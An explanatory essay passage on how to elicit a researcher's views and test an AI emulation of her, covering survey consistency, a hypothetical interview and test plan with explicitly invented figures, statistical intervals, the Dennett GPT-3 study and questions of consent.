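So switching doesn't prove that Pelc has no opinion, but Jenke and King haven't shown that everyone has one. Most of their questions asked people to choose between invented options, such as two candidates described by lists of attributes, and nobody has an existing opinion about an invented candidate. A mixture of people who answer at random and people with fixed views would also switch as often as a group in which everybody leans one way. Zaller later thought his own theory had neglected opinions that people hold but may be unable to express in a survey, which is another reason not to assume that someone who changes their answer has no opinion.

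How consistently people answer still depends partly on the question. In Jenke and King's surveys, almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, but 53% changed their answer to a long question about environmental regulation with a seven-point scale. People who spent two seconds on a question were no more consistent than if they had answered at random, and the benefit of extra time levelled off at about ten seconds. People who were very preoccupied when they started changed their answers 13 percentage points more often than those who weren't preoccupied at all. Pelc should therefore get short questions and enough time to read them, preferably not in the week of a grant deadline.

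### When an hour's thought reverses the answer

Suppose Pelc quickly says yes to compute limits, as most of her field would, but after thinking it through for an hour, she decides against a limit because it would keep researchers from studying the models that matter most.

An emulation that had reverted to the average would have matched Pelc's first answer. On unfamiliar topics, she may not have had time to disagree with her colleagues, so a test made up of quick questions can reward the fault it is meant to detect.

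The emulation's purpose determines which answer it should match. If the goal is to predict how Pelc will vote at a meeting next week, the quick answer is the better target, since she probably won't spend an hour preparing. A colleague who wants her judgment on a research plan needs the considered answer, because the value of asking her lies in the reasoning she would do if she had time. That answer is much harder to emulate, since the model has to roughly reproduce an hour of her thinking. If the answer is going out under her name, she should confirm it first.

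Asking her again a few weeks later helps the interviewer decide how much weight to give the considered answer. If she now opposes the limit at once, the hour changed her mind and the two targets are now the same. If she supports it again, she may have forgotten her argument or found a flaw in it. An hour alone with one argument can also persuade people of things they would drop after talking to a colleague. The interviewer should show her both answers and ask which she stands by, then put both in the corpus with their dates and the time she spent on each.

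According to Jenke and King, a retest measures randomness only if nothing relevant has changed in between and the person doesn't remember the first answer. A longer gap makes forgetting more likely but leaves more time for something relevant to change. A few weeks is a reasonable compromise for quick questions. But Pelc will certainly remember the hour she spent on compute limits, so her second answer on that subject shows whether she still agrees with her argument.

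### A ten-hour plan

Suppose Pelc offers ten hours. The plan below is an illustration that nobody has tried, and all the figures about her and her colleagues are invented.

The interviewer first needs a list of silent topics. Pelc's students, collaborators and funders write down questions they would like to ask her emulation. An assistant searches her corpus for each one and keeps those on topics where she has stated no view. Thirty colleagues answer a sample of the remaining questions, which shows how often the field agrees. Out of every 100 such questions, the topics might be:

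| Silent topic | Questions | Colleagues giving the majority answer | Questions the majority answer gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which experiments to fund | 30 | 60% | 12 |
| Compute limits | 20 | 65% | 7 |
| Safety tests of finished models | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| When to end a project | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| Which results to publish | 12 | 75% | 3 |
| Hiring | 5 | 80% | 1 |
| Whether AI could be conscious | 3 | 67% | 1 |

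The last column combines how often users will ask about a topic with how badly the average answer would serve them, assuming that Pelc disagrees with the majority as often as her colleagues do. Users ask about safety tests twice as often as about ending a project, but the average answer would be wrong equally often on both.

The interviewer chooses funding, compute limits, ending projects and publication for the interviews, and leaves out the other three topics entirely so that a test can include subjects on which the emulation has nothing from Pelc. Leaving out safety tests is a real loss, but the emulation can have her answers once the test is over.

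| Activity | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Checking the list of topics | 20 |
| Questionnaire with 80 items | 40 |
| Cases on the four chosen topics | 180 |
| Reasoning aloud about five new problems | 100 |
| Return visit three weeks later | 60 |
| 100 held-back questions | 100 |
| The same 100 questions, four weeks after that | 100 |

The questionnaire comes first, so the interviewer can concentrate on where Pelc differs from her colleagues. It covers only the four chosen topics. She gets 30 seconds per item, about twice as long as the survey respondents took, because the questions are more technical.

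Cases get the most time because they most resemble what users will ask. They include both her real decisions and invented choices between proposals. The interviewer divides the time roughly according to the last column of the topic table, with about 80 minutes for funding, 50 for compute limits, 30 for ending projects and 20 for publication.

Pelc reasons aloud through five problems, spending 20 minutes on each and giving a quick answer before she starts. The recordings show which quick answers she still holds after thinking the problem through. Four recordings go into the corpus, and the fifth is held back so that someone can later compare the emulation's reasoning with hers on a problem it hasn't seen her solve. One recording is far too little to score the emulation, but it might show that the emulation reaches the right answer for reasons Pelc would reject.

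On the return visit, the interviewer repeats the main questions from the earlier sessions without showing the researcher her earlier answers. They spend the rest of the hour on any answers that have changed. The builder then finishes the emulation and doesn't change it until the test is complete.

### What the held-back questions test

A *held-back question* is one that Pelc answers but whose answer is never given to the emulation. Somebody other than the interviewer should write these questions, because an interviewer who knew them might steer the conversation towards them. In this plan, they are all yes-or-no questions, and Pelc has a minute to answer each.

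Sixty of the 100 are new questions on the four interviewed topics. They test whether the emulation can extend what Pelc said about a topic to a case nobody raised with her. For example, she may have explained when she would pay for a replication instead of a new method, and a held-back question might ask her to choose between a replication and a larger computer.

The other 40 are about the three topics the interviewer avoided. They test whether the model has learned anything about Pelc that carries over to subjects she didn't discuss. Li and colleagues' topic swaps give little reason to expect a high score. But safety tests are much closer to Pelc's work on interpretability than AI consciousness is, so the tester should look at the score for each topic as well as the total.

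If the emulation beats the majority answer on the 60 but not on the 40, users have reason to trust it only on topics that Pelc has discussed, and any further hours should go to new topics. Without the 40, a good score could make the emulation look reliable on everything.

Asking Pelc every question twice shows how consistent she is, but some of her repeated answers may match by luck. Suppose she repeats her answer to 80 of the 100 questions. If she tossed a coin whenever she had no view, the 20 changed answers would imply about 40 coin tosses, and about 20 of the 80 repeated answers would be tosses that happened to match. Scoring the emulation on just those 80 removes only some of the noise, so the tester should report the score on all 100 questions too.

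The emulation should also answer each question several times. Jenke and King gave part of their survey to 1,500 simulated people run on Claude, who changed their answers much less often than real people did. An emulation that answers consistently can still be wrong about Pelc, but if it gives each of two answers half the time, there is evidently no view to compare with hers.

The test takes 200 minutes, a third of Pelc's time. Without it, nobody would know whether the other 400 minutes had achieved anything. Her test answers can be added to the corpus afterwards, but those questions can't then be used to test that emulation again.

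### How much 100 questions can prove

Suppose the emulation and the majority answer are both right on 50 of the 100 questions and both wrong on 20. The emulation alone is right on 20, and the majority answer alone is right on 10. The emulation scores 70% and the majority answer 60%, a gain of 10 points.

A different set of 100 questions would have given a somewhat different gain. If $b$ is the number that only the emulation gets right, $c$ is the number that only the majority answer gets right, and $n$ is the total, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

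$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With $b$ = 20, $c$ = 10 and $n$ = 100, this is 0.10 ± 0.106, so the gain could plausibly be anything from about −1 to 21 points. The emulation may be much better than the average answer or no better at all. On the 40 questions from topics the interviewer avoided, the same proportions would give an interval from about −7 to 27 points.

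The tester could use the 200 minutes to ask 200 questions once each. With the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about 3 to 17 points, which excludes zero. But the tester would have no measure of Pelc's retest consistency to compare the scores with.

Choosing better questions would take less of Pelc's time. The emulation and the majority gave the same answer to 70 of the 100 questions, so her replies to those couldn't show which predicted her better. The tester can find out where the two differ before asking her anything. Suppose the tester drafts about 330 questions, finds that the two differ on 100, and asks Pelc only those. If the emulation is right on two thirds of them, its lead over the majority across the whole set is still 10 points, but the interval is now about 4 to 16. The drawbacks are that her colleagues must answer more than three times as many questions, and that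 the 100 answers no longer show how often the emulation is right overall.

All these intervals assume that the questions are independent. Answers to ten questions about one grant scheme will tend to be right or wrong together, which makes the real uncertainty larger. However many questions Pelc answers, the result applies only to her. Finding out whether ten hours of elicitation works for researchers in general would require repeating the exercise with other researchers.

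### A test with a real philosopher

Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, ran a test in which the original answered new questions himself. They fine-tuned GPT-3, a model from 2020, on the works of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher best known for his writing on consciousness and free will. The experiment had three stages:

1. Dennett answered ten philosophical questions.
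2. The model answered each question four times, and the researchers did not pick out its best answers.
3. Readers saw the five answers to a question together and tried to identify the one by Dennett.

The 25 experts on Dennett's work identified his answer 51% of the time, where guessing would have been right 20% of the time. The researchers had expected about 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. A group of 302 readers of a philosophy blog did about as well as the experts. Another 98 people with no particular background in philosophy did little better than chance at picking out the human philosopher's answer.

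This was impressive for such an old model, but the experiment measured whether readers could recognise Dennett's answer, and a model can sound like him while contradicting him. Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel (2022) published some of the model's early answers in *How far can we get in creating a digital replica of a philosopher?* They asked it four times what Dennett would think about whether AI could have phenomenal consciousness (subjective experience). Two answers leaned towards yes and two towards no. None made the point they would have expected from Dennett, that the term is misleading.

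The ten questions in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* covered themes that Dennett had written about, so a good answer could have come straight from his books. All the wrong answers came from the model rather than from a philosopher who shared much of his outlook, so we can't tell how much of the model's success was specific to Dennett. He answered each question only once, and later wished he had added to his answer about robots.

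Pelc's test should therefore score answers on their content, using her own replies as the standard. Strasser and colleagues point out that an author and the experts on that author may disagree about what the author would say. Pelc also needs to answer before she sees the emulation's version. If she first reads a persuasive argument in her own style, she may adopt it, and the emulation will appear to have predicted an opinion she took from it.

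### When the original changes her mind

Some of Pelc's answers will go out of date, and if she answers a question only twice, a change of mind looks the same as random switching. Zaller and Feldman cite analyses suggesting that nearly all of the public's switching is random, based on surveys that asked people the same questions three or five times. Researchers probably change their minds more often, because new results keep appearing in their field.

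A short check every six months could help show whether Pelc's views have moved. Suppose she changed 20% of her answers between the two rounds of held-back questions. She now answers 20 of those questions again, which takes 20 minutes. Four changes from her last answers would be normal for her. Nine or more would happen by chance only about 1 time in 100, so they would be good evidence that her views had moved.

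The interviewer can also prepare for particular changes of opinion. Suppose Pelc opposes a compute limit because she believes findings from small models don't hold in large ones. When somebody publishes strong evidence against that claim, the people maintaining her emulation should ask her again about compute limits and anything else that rests on it. They shouldn't rely on the emulation to revise its own answers, since the models in Li and colleagues' study often missed changes of opinion.

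Old answers should stay in the corpus, marked with their dates and whatever replaced them. A user may want to know what Pelc thought before the new evidence, and the change shows what kind of evidence persuades her.

### What the original has agreed to

Pelc may agree to the interviews because her students want advice while she is travelling. Two years later, a funder might want to use her emulation to score grant proposals, or a company might want to train a commercial model on her transcripts. Her agreement to the first use doesn't cover the others, and she might have spoken less freely if she had known about them.

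Strasser and colleagues worked closely with Dennett and shared sample outputs only with his explicit permission. Asking permission each time is practical for a handful of examples in a paper, but Pelc can't approve every answer an emulation gives to hundreds of users. She could instead approve kinds of use in advance and keep case-by-case permission for anything people publish or attribute to her. Users also need a clear warning that the emulation may give answers she never would. Strasser and colleagues worried in particular that students would rely on such a model instead of reading the author.

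The researcher should know before the first session whether she can withdraw. The builder can delete transcripts from a prompt in a minute, but removing their influence from a fine-tuned model generally means fine-tuning the original model again without them.

Pelc might decline to discuss a former colleague's work, but her emulation will still produce an opinion about it if a user asks. The corpus should therefore include her refusals and an instruction for the emulation to refuse as well.

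Case-by-case permission also stops when the person who gives it dies. Dennett died in 2024, so he can't approve any more of his model's answers. Strasser and colleagues had already noted that their method wouldn't work for dead authors, and they left open how much control an author's heirs should have. Pelc can decide while she is alive whether anyone may keep using her emulation after her death, and who may change it.
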